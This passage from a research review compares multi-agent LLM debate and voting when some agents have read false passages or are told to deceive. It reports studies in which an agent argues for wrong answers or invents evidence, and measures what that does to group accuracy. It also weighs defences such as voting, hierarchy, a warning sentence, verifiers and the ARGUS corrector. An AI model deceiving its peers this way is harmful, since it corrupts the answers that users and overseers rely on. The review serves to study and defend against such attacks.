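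InternLM's groups produced the most similar code of any model, but their task success rate was only 5%. Because a group can be consistent without being right, the task success rate is the best guide to whether the false belief did harm. The table shows this rate in per cent.

| Model | No false belief | ROME | MEND | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.7 | 29.9 | 28.9 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 71.7 |
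| InternLM-7B | 5.0 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

A single false belief changed the success rate by less than two points in every case. Ju and colleagues attribute this to "self-repairing", in which the group avoids the disputed function and solves the problem another way. In one problem, the false belief was that "add()", rather than "append()", adds an item to a list. The Qwen groups used "append()" in all five attempts without this belief, but in three of the five attempts with it, they avoided "append()" and built the new list by hand.

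Across all the problems, the share of programs that avoided the disputed knowledge rose only slightly, by 1 to 3 points from 62% for Qwen and by 3 to 6 points from 78% for InternLM. Most programs did not need the disputed function, which probably explains more of the stability than any repair does.

The false beliefs may also have been too weak to mislead. Ju and colleagues varied the number of coders and the number of rounds for Llama, using the version that adds text to the context. In all five setups, groups with a false belief had a higher success rate than groups without one, by up to 5 points. Text that names the wrong function may still remind a coder that the problem calls for removing duplicates.

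Ju and colleagues found a limit when they edited the parameters of Llama's coder to give it ten false beliefs per problem. The share of attempts that produced code fell from 99% to 62%, and the similarity between attempts fell from 37% to 21%. They describe this as a collapse, but the success rate fell only from 29.9% to 28.4%. When they put ten false beliefs in the context instead, the group still produced code in 97% of attempts. The groups may have produced code less often because so many edits damaged the coder in general, rather than because they could no longer work around its false beliefs.

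Ju and colleagues also found that mixing models helped some groups. Replacing two of the three Llama coders in a group with Qwen and InternLM raised the success rate from 31% to 47%. They take this as a sign that differences in knowledge help. But all-Qwen groups scored 71%, so the gain may come from adding a stronger programmer.

None of these experiments includes an edited coder working alone or a set of coders who never communicate. The results show that one false belief did little harm to these groups, but not that discussion was the reason. The two unedited coders may have written the code that mattered, or the edited coder may have worked around the problem without help.

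Ju and colleagues acknowledge that the results also may not carry over to factual questions. A programmer can remove duplicates from a list in several ways, but a group that has the wrong country for calling code 855 has no other way to reach the correct answer.

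## What if an agent spreads the falsehood on purpose?

A deceptive agent usually does more harm in a debate than an honest agent that has read a false passage. The honest agent may change its mind, while the deceptive one has instructions to keep defending its answer. In the main study of such debates, groups with one deceptive agent in three always ended up less accurate than a single honest agent, and nearly always less accurate than a vote that included the same deceptive agent.

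### An agent that never updates

In the debates that Becker and colleagues ran, exposed agents corrected enough of their own errors to roughly offset the errors that spread to the other agents. If the misled agent never changes its answer, it can still spread errors, but there are no corrections to offset them.

The urn model from Choi and colleagues, in which an agent's belief shifts a little towards every answer it reads, shows how this adds up. Suppose that two honest agents start with a belief of 0.8 in Cambodia and the third starts with 0.2, each with a total weight of 5. If the third agent updates like the others, all three beliefs move towards their average of 0.6. If it answers Laos every time, one of the three units of weight that each honest agent adds per round always goes to Laos. For an honest agent with belief h and total weight W,

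expected h after the next round = h × (W + 2)/(W + 3)

The table shows the honest agents' expected belief in Cambodia.

| Rounds of debate | Third agent updates | Third agent never updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.671 | 0.591 |
| 10 | 0.629 | 0.442 |

After one round, the two cases hardly differ. With more rounds, the middle column stays at or above 0.6 while the last column keeps falling towards zero, so a longer debate helps the deceptive agent.

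Real agents may not give a stubborn agent this much influence. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), the average opinion barely moved when up to a tenth of the agents were stubborn. The stubborn agents mostly kept the others from agreeing. With Mistral, for example, the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 91% to 10%. Similarly, in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), one to four malicious agents in a group with eight honest ones often blocked agreement but rarely led the group to an invalid choice. But neither study had agents debate questions of fact, where a deceptive agent can argue for its answer as well as repeat it.

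When agents vote instead of debating, a deceptive agent can't persuade the others, but its vote still counts. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, work through an example in which the deceptive agent is always wrong and two honest agents are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other. A vote among the three is right 64% of the time, compared with 90% if all three are honest. More honest voters are needed to beat a single honest agent's 80%. Under the same assumptions, a vote among four honest agents and one deceptive agent is right 82% of the time.

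### One deceptive agent among three

Amayuelas and colleagues tested this with five older models. They used Du and colleagues' procedure with three copies of a model, one of which was told to defend a wrong answer. The questions came from four multiple-choice tests: MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and Scalr (US Supreme Court cases). For each test, they drew 100 questions and ran the debates five times.

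When one agent is deceptive, a vote on the agents' first answers serves as a matched vote. The table shows average percentage accuracy across the four tests. The first column of figures is the average accuracy of the honest agents' first answers.

| Model | One honest agent | Vote before discussion | Vote after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 67 | 67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56 | 47 | 23 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 53 | 44 | 33 |
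| Qwen1.5-14B | 49 | 41 | 27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48 | 37 | 18 |

With GPT-3.5, the deceptive agent's vote lowered accuracy by about 9 points, and the discussion lowered it by another 24. Discussion also lowered accuracy more than the vote did with Yi, Qwen and Llama. The Llama groups ended with 11% accuracy on MedMCQA, where random guessing would score 25%.

After debate, accuracy was lower than a single honest agent's in all 20 combinations of model and test, and lower than the vote's in 18. In the other two, discussion raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 3 points on TruthfulQA and 9 points on Scalr.

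GPT-4o may have resisted persuasion better than the other models, but it also didn't reliably argue for the wrong answer when assigned to. On MMLU, the agent assigned to defend a wrong answer gave the right one 33% of the time in the first round and 16% in the last. Each debate used the same model for both roles, so the results can't separate a strong defence from a weak attack. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) gives some support to both explanations. Models that reason at length before answering held on to their initial beliefs more firmly than ordinary models, but they were also much more persuasive when others could read their reasoning.

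Longer debates did not help. When Amayuelas and colleagues extended the discussion on TruthfulQA to as many as nine rounds, honest agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Final accuracy rose as the group grew from two agents to six, with one always deceptive, because the extra honest agents outnumbered the deceptive one. But the discussion was still harmful, since accuracy fell from round to round by about as much as in smaller groups.

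Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) reach much the same conclusions in *When collaboration fails*. One deceptive agent lowered a group's accuracy by 10–40%, almost the same range that Amayuelas and colleagues give, and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably prevent these effects. Such figures measure the damage to the group's own performance, so they don't show whether a vote or one honest agent would have done better.

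*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions to compare a deceptive agent with an honest one running on the same model. Three honest copies of Llama-3.1-70B debated difficult mathematics problems for five rounds and ended with an average accuracy of 42%. When an honest GPT-OSS-120B replaced one copy, the honest agents' accuracy rose to 71%. When a deceptive GPT-OSS-120B took the same place, the two remaining Llama agents ended at 22%. Adding a stronger model to a group can therefore lower the group's accuracy instead of raising it if that model is deceptive.

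A deceptive agent can do harm even if it is no stronger than the other agents. Nilayam and colleagues also made one of the Llama copies deceptive and looked at problems that every honest agent had solved at first. At least one honest agent ended with a wrong answer on 31% of these problems, compared with 14% when all three agents were honest. This difference probably understates the harm, because the group with a deceptive agent had only two honest agents that could go wrong.

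With GPT-4.1, the same measure hardly changed on the mathematics problems (8.7% to 9.1%), but it rose from 0.4% to 7.3% on a test of scientific reasoning. In mathematics, two opposite effects largely offset each other. In some debates, the deceptive agent drew the others to its wrong answer, while in others, its presence stopped them from abandoning a right one. Nilayam and colleagues studied how individual honest agents revised their answers, so their results don't show how the groups would compare with a vote.

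### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

These studies had no honest but mistaken agents to compare with the deceptive ones. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested both kinds in the same system, a "mixture of agents". Three agents respond to a question, three more read those responses and write their own, and a final model, the aggregator, reads the second set and gives the answer. Agents only pass messages forward, so they never have to respond to criticism as they would in a debate.

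One test used multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator could not see the passage and had to answer from the other agents' arguments. Honest agents had the passage and the correct answer. A "promoter" argued in good faith for a wrong answer that it took to be correct. An "opposer" argued against the correct answer and could make claims that the passage did not support. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama-3.1-70B answered correctly as the aggregator.

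| Misleading agents, out of six | Promoters | Opposers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 97 |
| 1 | 96 | 88 |
| 3 | 79 | 39 |
| 4 | 62 | 29 |
| 6 | 27 | 8 |

One promoter lowered the group's score by one point, while one opposer lowered it by ten. Three promoters lowered it by 19 points and three opposers by 58. The opposers could invent evidence and attack the right answer, so their refusal to change their view doesn't fully explain the gap.

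The opposers' position gives better evidence on that point. When three opposers filled the second layer, where they read the honest agents' arguments before writing, the aggregator was right 64% of the time. When they filled the first layer and had nothing to read, it was right only 23% of the time, even though the three agents reporting to it had the correct answer. Wolf and colleagues found that honest arguments weakened the opposers' arguments, and that opposers in the second layer did more harm when they ignored what they had read. Even an agent instructed to deceive may become less effective if it takes in what honest agents write.

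Llama scored 46% on these questions without help, so three opposers could leave it worse off than no advice. But Llama was guessing about a passage it had not seen, and a single honest agent with the passage would do much better. Wolf and colleagues did not test a plain vote with the same number of deceivers. With one opposer in the second layer, a plain vote would almost certainly have beaten the aggregator's 88%, since the other two agents had the right answer.

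A group is more vulnerable when each agent has only part of the passage. With Mixtral as the aggregator, one opposer that ignored the others cut accuracy from 93% to 44%. Removing that opposer and the excerpt only it had read raised accuracy by 45 points. The false testimony in Yan and colleagues' stories caused a similar collapse, but in this experiment the group did not need the deceiver's evidence.

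The other test, AlpacaEval 2.0, allows a fairer comparison with one model working alone. It has 805 open-ended questions, and for each one a judge model chooses between the system's response and one from GPT-4. After a correction for length, Llama-3.1-70B won 38.1% of these comparisons alone and 49.2% as the aggregator of an honest group. With one deceptive agent in the group, the seven-model system won 37.9%, so it lost its entire advantage over the single model.

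That agent ran on Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model in the experiment. In separate tests, the win rate was 44% with one deceptive agent, 38% with two and 25% with three, so a group with one deceiver can sometimes still beat a single model. The win rate measures which response a judge prefers, which is only loosely related to whether the response is true.

### Which group structures lose least?

A deceptive agent's influence also depends on who reads its work and whether they have anything to compare it with. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares three structures. In a linear group, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat group, the agents talk as equals, as in an ordinary debate. In a hierarchical group, one agent oversees others that may also talk among themselves, such as a judge who hears two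 debaters.

They tested two existing systems of each kind on programming, mathematics puzzles, translation and text evaluation. One agent in each system was faulty, either because it was told to make subtle errors or because a program inserted errors into its messages. The table shows average scores out of 100 with GPT-4o.

| Structure | No faulty agent | Instructions to err | Inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
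| Hierarchical | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| Flat | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 |
| Linear | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 |

Hierarchical groups lost an average of 5.5 points across both kinds of fault and both models tested (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o), compared with 10.5 for flat groups and 23.7 for linear groups.

A single GPT-4o agent with no fault scored 60.5. Hierarchical groups with a faulty agent scored at least as high, flat groups matched it or scored lower, and linear groups scored far lower. With GPT-3.5, a single agent scored 48.0, and only the hierarchical groups came close (46.6 and 48.1). These comparisons are rough because two of the six systems handled only programming. On programming, a single GPT-3.5 agent solved 58% of the problems, while the six systems solved between 27% and 54% when a program inserted errors into one agent's messages.

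Huang and colleagues think hierarchy helps because the agent at the top sees several versions of the same work and can notice when one is wrong. In a linear group, the next agent sees only one version. If this explanation is right, much of the protection comes from having independent attempts to compare, which a vote also provides. Huang and colleagues did not test a vote with the same faulty agent, so their results can't show whether a top agent does better than a vote.

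A smaller experiment is closer to the debates in the other studies. Four GPT-3.5 agents solved mathematics puzzles, either all exchanging answers or working under a leader. When everyone exchanged answers, accuracy fell from 28% to 20% or 16%, depending on the kind of fault. With a leader, it fell from 36% to 30% or 28%. The test has only 50 puzzles, so each drop amounts to three to six puzzles.

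Hierarchy offers less protection when the faulty agent is higher up. In one hierarchical system, the score on the puzzles fell to 16% when only the agent that solves the problem was told to make errors. It fell to 14% when the solver and the reviewing agent were both told to, and to 2% when the solver and the planning agent were. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, an honest team leader had to decide whether to accept a wrong solution from a misleading advisor. The outcome depended heavily on the task, the number and order of the agents, and even their names.

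GPT-3.5 agents instructed to make mistakes gradually stopped following those instructions and began fixing the mistakes when other agents asked them to. GPT-4o agents kept following their instructions, and the average loss rose from 11 points to 18. GPT-4o's resilience in the debates run by Amayuelas and colleagues therefore does not guarantee that groups become safer as models improve, because a more capable model can also deceive more persistently.

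## What makes a group more resistant?

The most effective defence in Becker and colleagues' debates was also the simplest, a single sentence telling the agents that extra information may be unreliable. The rule for choosing the group's answer also matters, but which rule works better depends on how many agents have read the false passage. Adding a verifier agent did not help, and the evidence for mixing different models is weaker than the method's reputation suggests.

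### Voting or the last speaker

The table compares the two decision rules in Becker and colleagues' three-agent debates. Each figure is accuracy under the last-speaker rule minus accuracy under voting, in percentage points, so a negative number means voting did better.

| Test | Model | 0 of 3 exposed | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | Llama-3.3 | +1 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| CWQ | GLM-4.7 | +1 | +4 | +9 | +9 |
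| CWQ | GPT-OSS | 0 | −3 | 0 | +1 |
| ETHICS | Llama-3.3 | +1 | −13 | 0 | +6 |
| ETHICS | GLM-4.7 | 0 | −7 | +3 | +4 |
| ETHICS | GPT-OSS | +1 | −8 | −1 | 0 |
| WinoGrande | Llama-3.3 | +1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| WinoGrande | GLM-4.7 | +1 | −2 | +1 | +7 |
| WinoGrande | GPT-OSS | +1 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

When one agent is exposed to misinformation, voting on the answer is safer than letting the last speaker decide. Voting did 6 to 13 points better with all three models on ETHICS and with GPT-OSS on WinoGrande. Most of this difference comes from debates in which the exposed agent happened to speak last.

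When all three agents are exposed, the last-speaker rule does as well as voting or better, by up to nine points. Becker and colleagues suggest that the last speaker, having read the exchange, combines the answers better than a vote does. Their prompts may explain why. When voting, each exposed agent sees its false passage again and the list of proposed answers, but not the discussion, so it no longer has any argument that had made it doubt the passage. A vote can also end in an unresolved tie, which the last-speaker rule avoids.

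In the five-agent debates on WinoGrande, voting did better in only two of the 18 combinations of model and exposure level, by one or two points. The exposed agents were a minority in both. Voting may have had less of an advantage in these larger debates because a lone exposed agent speaks last less often when there are more agents.

Kaesberg and colleagues found that the better rule also depends on the task. They compared four kinds of voting with three rules that end the debate once enough agents agree. They used three copies of Llama-3-8B and planted no falsehoods. The table shows average scores out of 100. The voting average leaves out approval voting, which let agents vote for as many answers as they liked. Agents often voted for every answer, and 59% of debates with approval voting ended without a decision.

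| Test | Type | Voting | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | Knowledge | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reasoning | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR | Reasoning | 54.8 | 28.4 |

On average, agreement rules scored 2.8 points higher than voting rules on knowledge tests, while voting rules scored 13.2 points higher on reasoning tests. But almost all of the advantage on reasoning comes from two tests, MuSR (murder mysteries) and SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension). Debates with voting also lasted longer, since agents could not vote until after the third round, while groups using an agreement rule finished after 1.4 rounds on average.

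Of Becker and colleagues' three tests, CWQ is the closest to a knowledge test, and on it the last-speaker rule did at least as well as voting in 11 of 12 cases. This loosely fits Kaesberg and colleagues' result. They think agreement works on knowledge questions because several agents must accept a statement before the group adopts it. But under the last-speaker rule, one agent can overrule the other two, so Kaesberg and colleagues' results don't support letting the last speaker decide when one agent may be misled.

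They also tried two ways of keeping agents' answers more independent. All-Agents Drafting, in which every agent writes an answer before reading anyone else's, improved scores by up to 3.3%. Collective Improvement, which limits how much the agents communicate while they refine their answers, improved scores by up to 7.4%. Drafting first might help in Becker and colleagues' debates, where an exposed agent that speaks early can influence the others' first answers. But neither method has been tried with false passages.

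### A one-sentence warning

Becker and colleagues warned agents that any extra information given to participants might be unreliable or incorrect, and asked them to check it against their own knowledge and the task. They added this warning to every agent's instructions, whether or not the agent had a passage, and repeated it when agents stated their final answers and voted. The warning requires no extra responses from the models.

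The table shows accuracy, in per cent, when all three agents had read the false passage.

| Test | Model | Voting, no warning | Voting, warning | Last speaker, no warning | Last speaker, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | Llama-3.3 | 38 | 42 | 40 | 44 |
| CWQ | GLM-4.7 | 24 | 36 | 36 | 47 |
| CWQ | GPT-OSS | 29 | 45 | 30 | 47 |
| ETHICS | Llama-3.3 | 43 | 54 | 47 | 60 |
| ETHICS | GLM-4.7 | 48 | 64 | 55 | 74 |
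| ETHICS | GPT-OSS | 42 | 56 | 43 | 59 |
| WinoGrande | Llama-3.3 | 50 | 58 | 51 | 63 |
| WinoGrande | GLM-4.7 | 45 | 62 | 51 | 74 |
| WinoGrande | GPT-OSS | 48 | 65 | 45 | 73 |

The warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under the last-speaker rule. Only Llama's gain on CWQ was small enough to be due to chance. The warning combined with the last-speaker rule scored highest in all nine rows, but much of the harm usually remained. On ETHICS, for example, GPT-OSS reached 59%, compared with 86% for a single agent that had never seen the passage.

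With one exposed agent, the warning helped less, because the other two often outvoted it anyway. Under voting, the warning produced clear gains in three of the nine combinations: GPT-OSS on ETHICS (9 points), GPT-OSS on WinoGrande (10 points), and Llama on WinoGrande (6 points). On ETHICS, the warned debates still scored about 3 to 11 points below a matched vote without the warning. On WinoGrande, they scored 3 or 4 points above that vote with GLM and GPT-OSS, and 3 points below it with Llama.

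A warning could also make agents ignore good information. Becker and colleagues tested this by giving the warning to groups that had read relevant true passages and to groups that had read no passages. Under voting, the warning changed accuracy by −6 to +3 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Under the last-speaker rule, GLM's accuracy on WinoGrande fell by 5 points when all three agents had a true passage and by 7 when none had a passage, and both drops were probably not due to chance.

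The lack of a significant cost under voting is weaker evidence on CWQ, the test on which true passages helped most. Three true passages had raised the accuracy of debates there by 14 to 16 points. With the warning, accuracy was 3 to 6 points lower for all three models. Each loss could be due to chance, but together they suggest that the warning may give up some of the benefit of true information. If GLM's 6-point loss were real, its 11-point gain with false passages would make up for it only if more than about a third of the passages were false:

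6 / (6 + 11) ≈ 0.35

Becker and colleagues tested the warning only in debates, not with a single agent or a matched vote, so it is unclear whether a developer who uses the warning also needs a debate. Suppose the warning raised a single exposed agent's accuracy by as many points as it raised the accuracy of a fully exposed debate under voting. In the same task format, the warned agent would then beat the unwarned debate in five of the nine combinations and practically tie in a sixth. With GPT-OSS on WinoGrande, for instance, the warned agent would score about 56%, compared with 48% for the debate.

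The warning might help a single agent less than it helps a debating group, because in a debate it can also make agents doubt claims their peers took from a passage. Or it might help a single agent more, since no peers are repeating the falsehood. Rerunning the single-agent test and the matched votes with the warning added would settle this with little extra work.

### Why the verifier did not help

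Becker and colleagues also added a verifier, an agent that reads the whole debate just before the final answers and the vote. It lists every claim that the question itself does not support and rates each one as plausible or doubtful, without giving an answer of its own. The other agents then receive this list. Becker and colleagues tested the verifier in groups that had one exposed agent and used the voting rule.

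The verifier's list changed 2% to 25% of the final answers but never made the groups more accurate. On ETHICS, it lowered accuracy by 7 points with Llama and 8 with GLM. The baseline for these figures is debates in which the agents repeated the final stage without the list, because repeating the stage can change the result by itself. With GPT-OSS on WinoGrande, accuracy with the verifier was 3 points higher than in the original vote, but only 1 point higher than in the repeated vote without the list.

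Becker and colleagues blame the timing, since the list arrives after the agents have stated their solutions. The prompt for the final answer makes a late change even harder, because it instructs each agent to take the list into account but also to extract the solution from its previous response without modifying the text. The agents then vote, and they can choose only among the answers already proposed.

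The verifier's task may also be unsuitable for questions that agents answer from memory. In the calling-code debate, the question supports neither the story about confused travellers nor the fact that 855 is Cambodia's code. A verifier that followed its instructions would list both, and only its rating of each claim could help the other agents tell which is true. The results are therefore evidence against this verifier but not against checking claims in general.

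### Correcting messages during the work

A correction is more likely to help if it arrives before other agents have built on the false claim. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a system designed to make such early corrections when an attacker injects misinformation into a group of agents working on a task.

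ARGUS first identifies misinformation in the information passing between agents, then corrects it, using what Li and colleagues call "goal-aware reasoning". The aim is to revise a misleading message before it can affect the result of the task. Neither stage requires training, so a developer can add ARGUS to existing models.

In the calling-code debate, a system of this kind would have to detect the exposed agent's claim that travellers confuse the two codes and correct it before the third agent relied on it. The verifier would comment on the claim only after all three agents had discussed it.

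To test ARGUS, Li and colleagues built MisinfoTask, a collection of complex, realistic tasks. Across several kinds of attack, ARGUS reduced "misinformation toxicity", their measure of harm, by about 28% on average and raised the task success rate by about 10%. These appear to be relative changes, meaning that a group that completed 70% of its tasks under attack would complete about 77% with ARGUS.

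The results support correcting information while agents are still working. They show that ARGUS improves a group under attack, but not that the protected group does better than one agent or a vote. A developer could also give a single agent a corrected document. A corrector can only fix claims it can identify as false, so it may miss the obscure falsehoods that do the most damage to single models.

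### Do different models help?

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a group of different models might catch more of them. In a review of earlier research, Ferreira and colleagues found that, among the explanations for debate's gains, using a mix of models had the most consistently positive results. More recent experiments are less encouraging.

In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed groups occasionally beat the best group made up of copies of one model, but most scored between the best and the worst of those groups. A mixed group can therefore look good compared with its weaker model even when a developer would do better to use only the stronger one.

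*The Cost of Consensus* reports similar results for mixed groups of ten agents, five copies each of two small models. Mixed groups did worse than the better single-model group in six of eight comparisons. On hard arithmetic problems, Qwen groups scored 58.8% after debate, while mixed Qwen and Llama groups scored 33.7%. The mixed groups were also about as sycophantic as the others, so mixing models did not help agents resist their peers.

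One exception was the mix of Llama and Ministral, which scored 62.0% on the same problems, compared with 39.3% for Llama alone and 20.7% for Ministral alone. A mix can sometimes do far better than either of its members, but these experiments give no reliable way to predict which mix will. Wynn and colleagues likewise found that weaker members could make a mixed group perform worse.

None of these three experiments used false passages, and Becker and colleagues did not run mixed groups. Their figures for single agents still allow a rough estimate of how a mixed group might vote. Suppose one copy each of Llama, GLM and GPT-OSS answered the ETHICS questions and their mistakes were independent. Without the passage, the models are right 89%, 87% and 86% of the time, so a majority would be right about 96% of the time. With it, they are right only 33%, 23% and 32% of the time, so a majority would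 be right about 21% of the time, below the models' average of 29%.

Independence makes the vote less accurate here because each voter is usually wrong. A debate might still benefit from it, because at least one of the three would be right about 65% of the time and could persuade another. Real models would share some mistakes, so the true figures would all be closer to the models' average individual accuracy.

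For a vote, it may therefore matter more that the agents read different sources than that they run on different models.

### Choosing between a debate and a vote

How much a debate or a vote helps depends on whether the agents' sources fail independently or at the same time. GPT-OSS's scores on ETHICS, using debate with the voting rule, show how large the difference can be.

Suppose first that each agent uses its own source, and that each source has an independent probability of 0.1 of being false. The probability that no agent is exposed is 0.9³ = 0.729. The probabilities of one, two and three exposed agents are 0.243, 0.027 and 0.001. Weighting the accuracy at each exposure level by that level's probability gives the expected accuracy:

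vote: 0.729 × 0.868 + 0.243 × 0.848 + 0.027 × 0.386 + 0.001 × 0.301 ≈ 0.850

debate: 0.729 × 0.886 + 0.243 × 0.731 + 0.027 × 0.526 + 0.001 × 0.430 ≈ 0.838

The vote is about one point better than debate. The gap is largest, at about two points, when the probability of a false source is around 0.2. Debate does better once that probability passes about 0.4.

Now suppose that all three agents read the same source, which has the same 0.1 probability of being false. Either nobody is exposed or everybody is:

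vote: 0.9 × 0.868 + 0.1 × 0.301 ≈ 0.811

debate: 0.9 × 0.886 + 0.1 × 0.430 ≈ 0.840

Debate is now about three points better. A single agent with the same task format scores 0.863 without the passage and 0.321 with it, so its expected accuracy is 0.809 in both situations. The table compares the three methods, in per cent.

| Sources | Single agent | Matched vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 80.9 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
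| Shared | 80.9 | 81.1 | 84.0 |

Voting improves accuracy by four points over a single agent when agents have separate sources, but by almost nothing when they share one. With separate sources, debate adds nothing to the gain from voting. The last-speaker rule makes debate more sensitive to whether sources are separate or shared, with an expected accuracy of about 82.5% for separate sources and 85% for a shared one.

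These differences are small, come from one model and one test, and could easily change. When no agent was exposed, debate scored 1.8 points higher than the vote, a difference of two questions out of 114 that could well be chance. If the two methods were equal without exposure, debate's lead with a shared source would fall from 2.9 points to 1.3, and the vote's lead with separate sources would grow from 1.1 points to 2.5.

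Many real systems fall between the two extremes, for example when agents send different queries to the same search engine. If agents sometimes shared a source and otherwise used separate ones, debate would do better once they shared in more than about 28% of cases. That threshold rises to about 66% if the two methods are treated as equal when no agent is exposed. Two questions are therefore enough to change the advice for many systems, and debate uses far more tokens at either threshold.

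In the fully exposed GPT-OSS debates on ETHICS, the warning raised accuracy by 14 points under voting. If a shared source is false one time in ten and the warning does no harm when the source is true, it would raise accuracy by 1.4 points on average. That is slightly more than the 1.3 points gained from the same cases by replacing a vote with a debate.
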